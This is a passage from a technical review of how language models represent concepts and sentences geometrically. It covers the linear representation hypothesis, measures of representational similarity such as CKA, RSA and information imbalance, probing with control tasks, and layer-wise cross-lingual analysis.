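They tested the theory on WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups from general to specific. They used 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs, each with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary, and estimated a vector for each group from 70% of its words. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words with the feature and 0 for others. The held-out 30% of words averaged close to 1, and random words averaged close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words also averaged about 0. Results on LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

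Park and colleagues also calculated how adding the difference between two parent concepts changes the log odds between pairs of words. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Difference added | Pairs that contrast the parents | Pairs that contrast two children |
|---|---|---|
| From plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | From mammal to reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| From fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | From crystal to food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
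| From scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | From athlete to player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages for the children are close to zero, as predicted, but the spread is not small. A shift of 1.2 in the log odds multiplies the odds by more than three, so adding "animal" favours some mammals over some reptiles, and some reptiles over some mammals. The shifts are the same for every context because the context vector cancels out, so they describe how the output vectors are arranged. Park and colleagues also estimated the directions from the same words that they then compared.

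### How much of the geometry is due to chance

Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and whitening makes output vectors even closer to perpendicular. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these two facts explain the reported right angles and polytopes. It reports the same patterns for categories of unrelated objects, and even for untrained output vectors. It also reports that words for joy centred on zero along the sadness direction, although one would expect negative values because joy is the opposite of sadness.

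The post gives a simple case in which the theory can't fail. Suppose a model has as many dimensions as words, and whitening makes all the word vectors perpendicular. Then anyone can invent a category and its subcategories and find the predicted right angles.

Park, the first author of both papers, replied to this criticism. He agreed that the first version of the hierarchy paper had too few baselines, and described the controls he and his colleagues had since added. He also pointed out that the plot of joy and sadness didn't include a vector for joy. When he estimated one, its cosine with sadness was 0.22, so the two were not perpendicular.

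One of the new controls replaced each group's parent with a random group. The cosine between this random parent and the step from it to the child was far from zero, as geometry predicts. If two perpendicular vectors have equal length, subtracting one from the other gives a vector whose cosine with the subtracted one is −0.71. High dimension alone therefore can't explain the result for real parents, whose vectors are part of their children's vectors.

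But the right angles might have a less interesting cause. A parent's word list includes its child's words, so the two estimates share data. Because of this overlap, Park and colleagues found right angles even with shuffled vectors, which have no semantic structure. They then estimated each group's vector from its own random 70% of words, so that a child's words were no longer all among its parent's. The shuffled vectors now gave cosines of around −0.2, while the real ones stayed near zero. This gap supports a semantic effect, but a much smaller one than the near-perfect right angles first suggest.

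The polytopes are weaker evidence, because any three points that are not on one line form a triangle. Park answered that the theory also predicts each category's words will gather at its corner. In practice, the words were somewhat spread out.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the hierarchy to which words occur together.

### Concepts without word pairs

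Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object to defining concepts by pairs of single tokens. "The earth is flat" is untrue, but no single token makes it untrue. A pair can also be ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds the example of a Golden Gate Bridge feature, which has no natural counterpart to pair it with.

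Nguyen and Leng define a concept as a vector of length one and estimate it from pairs of prompts, such as truthful and untruthful statements. Each pair gives a difference $\delta_i$ between two hidden states. They assume that the directions of these differences scatter around the concept's true direction according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for directions. The most likely true direction is then

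$$\bar\lambda \propto \sum_i \frac{\delta_i}{\lVert\Psi\delta_i\rVert}$$

The matrix $\Psi$ sets how to measure length, either in the ordinary way or with the covariance used by Park and colleagues. This method divides each difference by its length before averaging, so every pair counts equally. The usual method averages the differences without dividing, so a pair whose difference is ten times longer counts ten times as much. The method with division can use hidden states from any layer and prompts of any length, so it can find directions for attributes of whole statements. However, it gives one direction per attribute, such as truthfulness, not a representation of what a particular statement claims.

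Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, has a different objection. The hierarchy paper treats "animal" as a list of the words for animals and leaves out the attributes that make something an animal. Xiong gives each attribute, such as "can fly", a direction $d_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$. An object with vector $v$ has the attribute if

$$v \cdot d_m \geq \tau_m$$

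The objects that pass this test lie on one side of a flat boundary, in a region called a half-space. A concept is the region where several half-spaces overlap. "Bird" might be the overlap of "has feathers", "lays eggs" and "can fly", and "eagle" adds "can hunt". Adding attributes makes the region smaller, which orders concepts from general to specific. Two concepts have a meet, which requires the attributes of both, and a join, which is the smallest concept that includes both. An order in which meets and joins always exist is called a lattice.

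Xiong tested this on three models, with objects from five areas of WordNet and attributes that GPT-4o had proposed and labelled. Each object's vector was the mean of the last-layer vectors for the tokens in its name, such as "German shepherd dog". For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the directions recovered attributes with an F1 score of 82.5 for animals and 71.5 for events, while random directions scored below 50. Predicting which concepts include which others was harder, with a best score of 77.1. The method scored higher than a simpler one based on averages in 14 of 15 comparisons, and lower on plants with Mistral-7B.

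Any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes produces a lattice, so finding one is not itself a discovery about the models. The evidence is the match between the recovered attributes and the labels, which is good but far from perfect. The examples of meets are less convincing. The meet of "horse" and "zebra" returned "horse", "pony", "stallion" and other words for horses, none of which also describes a zebra.

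### Several hypotheses under one name

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims. A feature can be a displacement added to a vector, a probe that reads a value from it, one component of a sum of features, or a subspace with more than one dimension. Months of the year are an example of the last, since models can arrange them in a circle, which no single direction can capture.

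Displacements and probes transform differently when the coordinates change. If every hidden state $h$ becomes $Ah$, a displacement $v$ becomes $Av$, but a probe $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same readings. Computers store both as lists of equal length, so they are easy to confuse. Yao and colleagues proved that no conversion between the two works for every choice of $A$ without further structure, such as an inner product. The covariance formula provides this structure for the output vectors.

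They recommend that researchers making a claim about a representation specify which changes of coordinates the claim should hold under, what kind of object it concerns, how to compute that object, and what property the object has. Their example is work by Arditi and colleagues on the direction associated with refusing a request. Arditi and colleagues added a vector along this direction to hidden states, an intervention whose effect depends on the vector's length. They also removed the hidden states' component along the direction, which depends only on the direction itself. Both interventions worked, but they support different claims.

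The parts of the geometry that affect a model's predictions also vary by layer. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, gave three decoder models problems of the form "Four months from March is". They moved the hidden state of the starting month towards a different month and, separately, the hidden state of the last token towards a different answer. Moving the starting month's hidden state had the larger effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and moving the last token's did in the rest.

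Haim and McNamee also compared hidden states from ordinary text with the predictions that followed. In late layers, vectors separated by smaller angles gave more similar predictions, while a vector's length carried information about the context that did not determine the prediction. This is partly because the model rescales vectors before the last step, which removes most differences in length. They conclude that directions can exist and be readable without affecting predictions, and that different layers may need different inner products.

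### What the next word reveals about a sentence

As a candidate sentence vector, $\lambda(x)$ can draw on every word of the context through attention, but the formula for the next token limits what it can contain. If two contexts give every token exactly the same probability, the difference between their context vectors must be perpendicular to every difference between output vectors. The differences between output vectors span the whole space if the covariance matrix has an inverse, as the causal inner product requires. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so the two context vectors are identical.

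Everything in $\lambda(x)$ therefore shows up in the probabilities of the next token, which are similar after "The doctor helped the lawyer" and "The lawyer helped the doctor". Small differences across tens of thousands of tokens could still carry a lot of information, but Park and colleagues define concepts only by attributes of the next word, such as its gender, its language or whether it names an animal, and who helped whom is not such an attribute.

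A longer prompt can turn it into one. If either sentence continues with "The person who received help was the", the odds of "lawyer" over "doctor" show whether the model has kept track of the roles. The direction from "doctor" to "lawyer" would measure this, but it contrasts professions rather than roles, so it would give the same reading for the reversed sentence followed by "The person who gave help was the", where the answer is also "lawyer".

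To answer either question, the model has to use what it computed about the sentence at earlier positions and in earlier layers. Park and colleagues leave those layers to future work, because their method estimates the inner product from the output vectors and so applies only to the last layer.

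## How similarity between sentence representations is measured

Researchers who study earlier layers use simpler measures than the causal inner product. Cosine similarity compares two sentences within one space. The other common measures compare two whole spaces. Researchers represent the same set of sentences in both spaces and check whether sentences that are close in one are also close in the other. The spaces can come from different layers, models or pooling rules.

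### Cosine similarity and anisotropy

For two sentence vectors $u$ and $v$, the cosine is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

It ignores the vectors' lengths. It also has no weights for the coordinates, so those with large values dominate the result.

A large component shared by two vectors can hide their differences. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100 and each has length $\sqrt{101}$, so their cosine is 0.99, all of which comes from the first coordinate. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0.5, 0.5), leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), whose cosine is −1. That value is uninformative, because subtracting the mean of just two vectors always leaves opposite ones. A larger sample gives a more useful result. If the set also contains (10, −1, 0) and (10, 0, −1), the mean is (10, 0, 0), and the first two vectors have a cosine of 0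 after it is subtracted.

Real models have this problem, the anisotropy that Ethayarajh corrected for with the average cosine of random pairs. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) also uses a second measure, the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors:

$$\text{MNR} = \frac{\left\lVert \frac{1}{M}\sum_i h_i \right\rVert}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \lVert h_i \rVert}$$

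Both are close to 1 when all the vectors point in similar directions. The second is 0.995 for the four vectors above. The average cosine would be close to 0 for vectors spread evenly in all directions. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) instead reports an average above 0.85 for random hidden states around the middle layers of every model in five families.

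A few coordinates can cause most of this. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel found that one to five "rogue dimensions" often dominated cosine similarity in the models they tested, so the measure could depend on less than 1% of the dimensions. These dimensions did not dominate the models' behaviour to the same degree, and they correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. When the researchers corrected for them, cosine similarity matched human judgments of word similarity better, and the quality of the vectors no longer seemed to decline in later layers. Part of the low self-similarity that Ethayarajh measured in upper layers may therefore come from these dimensions.

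*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found less concentration. The largest coordinate held about 9% of the total variance on average, and the top five held about 19%. The paper subtracted the mean first, so these figures leave out any effect of a coordinate that is large in every vector.

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean vector. *Compression Hacking* (2025) describes a stronger version that also removes the few directions along which the vectors vary most. Another option is to standardise the coordinates so that they all have the same mean and spread. These steps can discard information. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier dimensions play a role in prediction by favouring frequent tokens.

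### Comparing two whole spaces

Five sentences about a film, with invented positions in two spaces, are enough to work through the main measures by hand. Space $X$ has one coordinate, $x$, for how favourable a sentence is. Space $Y$ has one coordinate, $y = x^2$, for how strong the opinion is, whether good or bad.

| Sentence | $x$ | $y$ | Nearest in $X$ (its rank in $Y$) | Nearest in $Y$ (its rank in $X$) |
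|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was terrible | −2.1 | 4.41 | poor (2) | superb (4) |
| The film was poor | −1.0 | 1.00 | two hours long (2) | good (3) |
| The film was two hours long | 0.0 | 0.00 | good (1) | good (1) |
| The film was good | 0.9 | 0.81 | two hours long (2) | poor (3) |
| The film was superb | 2.0 | 4.00 | good (3) | terrible (4) |

**Neighbourhood overlap** is the average share of a sentence's $k$ nearest neighbours that are the same in both spaces. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, write it as

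$$\text{NO}_k(X, Y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|N_k^X(i) \cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_k^X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ sentences closest to sentence $i$ in $X$. With $k = 1$, only "The film was two hours long" keeps its neighbour, so the overlap is 0.2. The measure ignores exact distances and everything outside the chosen neighbourhood.

**Representational similarity analysis** (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each space, researchers fill in a table of the distances between all pairs of items, then correlate the two tables:

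$$\text{RSA}(X, Y) = \rho\left(\text{distances in } X,\ \text{distances in } Y\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is usually Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, not how much they differ. According to *Representational geometry*, the advantage of RSA is that nobody has to match the neurons in one brain to those in another, or to the units in a model. The film sentences form ten pairs, and their RSA score is 0.16, which is low partly because "terrible" and "superb" are the furthest pair in $X$ but the second closest in $Y$. RSA counts distant pairs as much as close ones.

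**Centred kernel alignment** (CKA) uses dot products between sentences instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the linear version as

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

$X$ and $Y$ are now matrices with one row per sentence and each column's mean subtracted, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) interprets CKA as a cosine between two tables, each listing the dot products for all pairs of sentences in one space.

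When each space has a single coordinate, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two coordinates. For the film sentences, $x$ determines $y$ exactly, but linear CKA is only 0.01 because it doesn't detect relationships like this one, where $y$ falls as $x$ increases on one side of zero and rises on the other.

Rotating a space or rescaling it uniformly leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it along one direction changes CKA, even though Park and colleagues showed that such a stretch can leave every prediction the same. Kornblith and colleagues accepted this sensitivity because they proved that a measure unaffected by all invertible linear changes can't distinguish representations that have at least as many independent coordinates as there are examples. Such a measure would be useless for comparing representations of 1,000 sentences with 7,168 numbers per vector.

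**Information imbalance**, which Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, depends on the direction of the comparison. For each sentence $i$, find its nearest neighbour $j(i)$ in $X$, then look up that neighbour's rank in $Y$, where rank 1 means closest:

$$\Delta(X \to Y) \approx \frac{2}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^Y_{i,\,j(i)}$$

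In the table, the ranks in $Y$ are 2, 2, 1, 2 and 3, which average 2. The ranks in the other direction are 4, 3, 1, 3 and 4, which average 3. So

$$\Delta(X \to Y) = \frac{2 \times 2}{5} = 0.8, \qquad \Delta(Y \to X) = \frac{2 \times 3}{5} = 1.2$$

With only five sentences, perfect prediction gives 0.4 and chance gives 1. The best possible score is $2/N$, which approaches 0 in large samples.

The two directions differ because $x$ determines $y$, but $y$ does not determine the sign of $x$. Two sentences that are almost equally favourable must be almost equally strong, but two equally strong sentences may be as different as "terrible" and "superb". In a very large sample with $x$ spread evenly from −1 to 1, $\Delta(X \to Y)$ would approach 0 and $\Delta(Y \to X)$ would approach 0.67.

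Glielmo and colleagues interpret the two numbers together. If both are near 0, the spaces are equivalent, and if both are near 1, they are independent. If only one is low, the space that predicts well contains the information in the other. If both are intermediate, the spaces share some information and each also has some of its own. The measure uses only nearest neighbours and ranks, so it ignores how far away the neighbours are and how the space is arranged at a larger scale.

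Acevedo and colleagues compared the four measures on 2,500 random ten-dimensional vectors and noisy linear transformations of them. Only information imbalance showed that the original vectors predicted the transformed ones better than the reverse. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) applied all four to decoder layers. Neighbourhood overlap and RSA gave no interpretable results, while CKA broadly agreed with information imbalance.

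### How chance inflates the scores

Two unrelated spaces can have a high CKA score. Gröger and colleagues showed that this chance baseline grows with the ratio of coordinates to samples. If both spaces were independent random noise with 7,168 coordinates and 1,000 sentences, linear CKA would be about 0.88. Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions, which lowers the baseline, but it can still differ between models of different widths. Neighbourhood overlap with $k$ neighbours and $N$ sentences has a baseline of $k/(N-1)$ at any width, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 sentences.

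Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling. They keep one space fixed, randomly reassign the vectors in the other to different inputs, and recompute the score, typically 200 times. The threshold $\tau$ is roughly the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.90 with a threshold of 0.88 becomes 0.17.

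Searching for the best match between layers adds a second bias. If two models have 60 layers each, there are 3,600 pairs to compare, and the highest of so many scores will be high partly by luck. Researchers can correct for this by applying each shuffle to all layers at once and recording the highest score each time, so that the threshold accounts for the search.

The correction weakened some of the evidence for an earlier finding that language and vision models become more alike as they improve. Gröger and colleagues tested this finding on 1,024 pairs of images and texts, using the mean of the token vectors for each text. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbourhood overlap stayed near 0.85. As models improve, they seem to become more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in the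 distances between items. The method assumes that the samples are interchangeable, so when sentences come in groups, such as several from one novel, the shuffling has to take the groups into account.

### Probes and control tasks

Researchers use probes to find out which properties of a sentence a vector encodes, since none of these measures shows that. A linear probe computes $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$ from a hidden state $h$, with $W$ and $b$ learned from labelled examples. Cheng and colleagues trained a small neural network as the probe on each layer to recognise surface, syntactic and semantic properties.

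The standard objection to probing is that a probe may learn the task itself. A large enough probe that received all the starting vectors in order could learn English grammar and work out who helped whom. Its success would then not be evidence of what the model had computed.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks as a check on probes. To test a probe for parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "doctor" might always be 7 and "helped" always 3. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

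Checking whether a probe can memorise random labels doesn't carry over directly from words to whole sentences. The words in a test set have usually occurred in training, but most test sentences are new, so the probe could not have memorised labels for them. One alternative is to train a probe to identify semantic roles in sentences about doctors and lawyers, then test it on sentences about cats and mice. The probe could still pass by learning that the first noun is the agent, so the test also needs passive sentences.

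### Near-perpendicular vectors with similar information

Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, used probes to check whether cosine similarity reflects shared information. They represented each sentence as the mean of its token vectors, the special token's vector, and the vector of one random token. For four encoders, they compared these three vectors by cosine on 1,000 English sentences, and they made further comparisons in five other languages. They then trained linear probes on 216 tasks.

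The table gives the cosine similarity between the first two vectors and the average scores of all three on tasks about word forms, such as subject-verb agreement.

| Model | Mean and special token, by cosine | Mean | Special token | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Dissimilar | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.559 |
| RoBERTa | Close | 0.667 | 0.339 | 0.521 |
| DeBERTa | Almost perpendicular | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.652 |
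| Electra | Almost perpendicular | 0.904 | 0.878 | 0.696 |

Electra's mean and special-token vectors are almost perpendicular but score nearly the same. RoBERTa's are close together, but one scores about twice as high as the other. In all four models, the mean vector is also close to the random token's vector but scores much higher. Nastase and Merlo group DeBERTa with Electra as models whose mean and special-token vectors perform similarly, but DeBERTa's scores differ by 0.13, which is not small.

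Similar scores could still come from different information, so a second experiment used 4,004 sentences with 14 phrase patterns, such as a singular noun phrase followed by a plural prepositional phrase and a singular verb phrase. A small network compressed each sentence vector to five numbers and used them to pick out another sentence with the same pattern from eight candidates. For Electra, a network trained only on mean vectors scored 0.997 on mean vectors and 0.999 on both special-token and random-token vectors. BERT's scores were just as high, but DeBERTa's never exceeded 0.33.

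A network that works on two kinds of vector must be using something they have in common, although the cosine between them can still be near zero. For example, the vectors (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) have a cosine of 0.01, but a probe that reads the third coordinate gets the same answer from both. The same probe gets opposite answers from (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98.

As with probes, the network may have learned to assemble the pattern itself rather than finding it in the sentence vectors. According to Nastase and Merlo, earlier experiments indicated that the vectors hold only clues from which the pattern could be assembled, such as phrase boundaries and grammatical number.

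The study is also limited evidence against everyday uses of cosine, because people normally compare two sentences represented in the same way, whereas Nastase and Merlo compared two representations of the same sentence. If all special-token vectors differed from all means by the same large offset, their cosine would be low even if they were otherwise identical. Nastase and Merlo did not report subtracting such an offset.

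The 216 tasks also provide little evidence about roles. On tasks about the participants in an event, such as whether someone acted deliberately, the three vectors' scores were identical to three decimal places in every model, so the choice of sentence vector probably didn't change the probe's input.

*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compares vectors for two different texts, as is more usual. The texts are expressions of measurement. Instead of cosine, it uses a trained linear model that can weight each coordinate's difference separately. The larger models in the Qwen family appeared to benefit from this change, which suggests that their vectors held information that cosine did not reflect.

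### Human ratings as a standard

Researchers usually check similarity scores against human ratings. In the STS Benchmark, people rated how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5. In SICK-R, they rated how related two sentences are, a broader concept than similarity, on a scale from 1 to 5. For STR-2022, annotators repeatedly chose the most and least related of four sentence pairs.

Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared the cosines from six encoders trained to produce text vectors with the human STS ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. All six encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, with Spearman correlations between 0.81 and 0.86, but their cosines were not comparable with one another. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another.

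Tacheny's remedy leaves the vectors alone and converts each encoder's cosine $s$ to the human scale. The simplest of the three conversions tested is an S-shaped curve, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to 5,749 rated pairs:

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

Calibration reduced the average gap between two encoders' scores on new pairs from 0.181 to 0.073. Among pairs that an encoder scored at least 0.8, the share that people also rated at least 0.8 rose from 29–73% across encoders to 80–85%. But the calibrated scores were too low for SICK-R and STR-2022, perhaps because sentences can be related without being similar. The calibration curve always rises, so it never changes which of two pairs scores higher, and an encoder that wrongly scores a reversed sentence above a paraphrase will still do so after calibration.

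The sentences about the doctor and the lawyer show why agreement with human ratings might not detect it. For each sentence, the table gives the number of distinct words shared with "The doctor helped the lawyer", divided by the number of distinct words in the two sentences combined.

| Sentence | Word overlap | Same claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer helped the doctor | 1.00 | No |
| The lawyer was helped by the doctor | 0.67 | Yes |
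| The attorney got help from the physician | 0.11 | Yes |
| Il medico ha aiutato l'avvocato | 0.00 | Yes |

Ranking the sentences by shared words puts the only one with a different meaning first. But in a typical collection of sentence pairs, those with more words in common also tend to be closer in meaning, so a measure that mostly reflects shared words can match human ratings well. People rating relatedness may also reasonably give the reversed sentence a high score, since it involves the same people and the same kind of act.

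Even if people rated such pairs strictly, a model's errors on them would barely lower the overall correlation. The STS test set has 1,379 pairs. If ten of them were reversals and a model placed each one too high by 80% of the ranking, its Spearman correlation would fall by only about 0.03, which is less than the difference between the best and worst of Tacheny's encoders. It is far more sensitive to check directly whether the original sentence is closer to its passive version than to its reversal, a check that a count of shared words fails.

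## How sentence meaning changes from layer to layer

A sentence and its translation use different words, often in a different order, but mean nearly the same thing. Researchers use this to look for the layers that encode meaning. They give a model many sentences in two languages and find the layers where the similarity between two sentences' representations in one language best predicts the similarity between their translations' representations in the other.

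### How the translation test works

Suppose a collection contains "The match lasted an hour", "He struck a match" and "The game went on for sixty minutes", along with their Italian translations. In an early layer, the first two sentences may be nearest neighbours because they share the word "match". Their translations, "La partita durò un'ora" and "Accese un fiammifero", share no content words and are probably far apart. In a layer that encodes meaning, the first sentence should be closest to the third in both languages. Information imbalance should be near 0 in such a layer, and near 1 in a layer where the neighbours in the two languages are unrelated.

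Because the test only compares distances within each language, the two languages can occupy different parts of the space without affecting the result.

The reasoning assumes that translations share only their meaning, but they also share names, numbers, a topic and a rough length. Unambiguous words cause a similar problem, since two sentences about a doctor both contain "medico" in Italian. A layer that encodes meaning should have a low information imbalance, but a low imbalance could also have other causes.

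### Translated novels in DeepSeek-V3

Acevedo and colleagues ran this test on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and on Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. They took 1,000 to 3,000 pairs of sentences from translated novels, each 40 to 80 tokens long. One sentence in each pair was in English and the other in Spanish, Italian, German, French, Dutch or Hungarian. They left out the last two tokens of every sentence, which were always punctuation and would have made the vectors look alike for trivial reasons.

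For all six languages, information imbalance was high in the first layers, reached its minimum in the central layers and rose again towards the end, though it was still lower in the last layer than in the first. Shuffling the translations, so that each English sentence had the wrong partner, brought the imbalance close to 1 in every layer, so the lower values depend on pairing each sentence with its own translation.

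The central minimum appeared with every pooling rule they tried, but its depth varied. Taking the mean of the last tokens gave the lowest imbalance, and the last token alone did much worse than several tokens together. Neighbourhood overlap between English and Italian gives a sense of the differences:

| Sentence vector | Highest neighbourhood overlap in any layer |
|---|---|
| Last token | about 0.1 |
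| Last 20 tokens, joined end to end | about 0.2 |
| Mean of the last 20 tokens | about 0.4 |

Acevedo and colleagues concluded that information about meaning is spread over many tokens. They suggest that averaging tokens works better than concatenating them because it removes information about exact positions, which differ between a sentence and its translation. This fits the results in the early layers, where averaging more tokens helped but concatenating more did not. CKA also peaked in the central layers, but for concatenated tokens it was very high in the first layers too, where the other two measures showed little similarity. The researchers attribute this to the length of the concatenated vectors, which have over 140,000 coordinates.

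They also checked how well the last token's nearest neighbours predict those of an earlier token in the same text. In DeepSeek-V3's first layers, the last token carried no information about a token five places back. The tokens were most informative about each other between 60% and 90% of the way through the network, just after the minimum for translations.

English vectors predicted those of the other languages better than the other languages' vectors predicted English, mainly in the last quarter of the network. In the middle layers, where prediction was best, it worked equally well in both directions, as expected if these layers hold information that doesn't depend on the language. In the first layers English was slightly less predictive, perhaps because of how the model splits words into tokens. Llama 3 8B showed a similar pattern, except that the difference disappeared in its last layer.

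Larger Llama 3 models had a lower imbalance between English and Italian, mostly in the inner layers, and DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest. For the same English text, the vectors of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B predicted each other equally well up to about the middle layer. In the second half of the layers, DeepSeek-V3's vectors predicted Llama's far better than Llama's predicted DeepSeek-V3's. The vectors also matched when both the model and the language differed. With English text in Llama 3 8B and Hungarian text in DeepSeek-V3, a central Llama layer best matched the DeepSeek-V3 layers between roughly 45% and 80% of the model's depth.

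Hungarian had a higher imbalance than the other five languages. To find out why, the researchers tested 12 languages on Qwen3-8B, including Russian, Chinese, Turkish and Finnish. Languages with more web content tended to have a lower best imbalance with English (correlation −0.86, excluding Chinese). Chinese was an outlier, perhaps because its web content was underestimated. With Chinese included, the correlation is −0.56 and no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

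### Which layers give the most useful sentence vectors

Sentence vectors also have practical uses, such as grouping articles or finding duplicate questions. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) took vectors from every layer of several models and scored them on 32 such tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

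*Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, gives average scores for three models. They include LLM2Vec, a version of Llama 3 adapted to produce text vectors, and Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

| Model | Last layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec, 8 billion parameters | 64.7% | 66.8% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 49.8% | 53.3% |
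| Mamba, 130 million | 46.9% | 50.9% |

Part of each gain may be luck, as in any search for the best layer. But the average score also peaks around the middle layers, and finding that peak doesn't require choosing a layer for each task.

The tasks measure more than sentence meaning. Six are clustering tasks, such as sorting scientific papers by field or posts by forum, and a vector that encodes only the topic could do well on them. Ten are classification tasks, such as identifying the emotion in a text. Nine compare the model's similarity scores for pairs of sentences with human ratings. These are closer to a test of meaning, but as the doctor and lawyer sentences showed, they barely penalise errors about who did what.

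### Compression as an explanation

Skean and colleagues explain the advantage of middle layers by compression. In their account, these layers discard noise while keeping the information that matters. They measure compression by how widely the token vectors of one text spread out. If $Z$ is a matrix with one row per token, the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$ give the amount of spread along each independent direction. Dividing each by their total gives shares $p_i$, from which they compute the prompt entropy:

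$$S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Low entropy means that a few directions account for most of the spread. In Pythia, entropy dips sharply in the middle layers. The dip is larger in bigger models and deepens during training, while the earliest layers soon stop changing. Replacing tokens with repeats of other tokens from the same text lowers entropy further, mainly in the middle layers, which suggests that these layers compress redundant text.

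Across the layers of Pythia-410M, entropy and the other measures of representation quality correlate strongly with task scores. This is weak evidence of causation, since any measure that changes smoothly and peaks or dips in the middle layers will correlate with scores that peak there. Mamba is a more serious problem for a causal explanation, because its entropy is much flatter across layers than Pythia's, yet it gained at least as much from using an intermediate layer.

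Low entropy also doesn't have to mean that a layer has discarded information. The formula depends on the lengths of the vectors, so a single very long one can lower it, as three invented sets of token vectors show:

| Three token vectors | Shares of the spread | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, equal lengths | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Perpendicular, equal lengths | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Perpendicular, lengths 10, 1 and 1 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 |

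The third set is almost as "compressed" as the first, although its vectors are as distinct in direction as those in the second.

The training objective may explain more. A model that predicts the next token has to choose among particular words, and its last layers may specialise in this and lose other information. Mamba also predicts the next token, so its gain fits this account. Among image models, Skean and colleagues found that four with other objectives, such as classifying an image or filling in its missing parts, gave better features at each successive layer, while AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, did best in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues found the same contrast using pairs of images of the same kind of object. Imbalance was lowest at about 42% of the depth in ImageGPT, which predicts images piece by piece, and at the end in DINOv2, which learns to match different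 views of an image.

### Convergence across layers

Another way to study depth is to follow one text's vector through all the layers. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, did this for GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They measured whether related texts move together with a convergence index:

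$$\text{CI}(l) = D_{\text{between}}(l) - D_{\text{within}}(l)$$

Here $D_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between members of a category at layer $l$, and $D_{\text{between}}$ is their average distance from texts outside the category, after scaling all vectors to length one. The index was near zero in early layers and peaked at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.53 in Qwen2.5 and 0.58 in TinyLlama. With random category labels, it stayed at 0.02 or 0.03.

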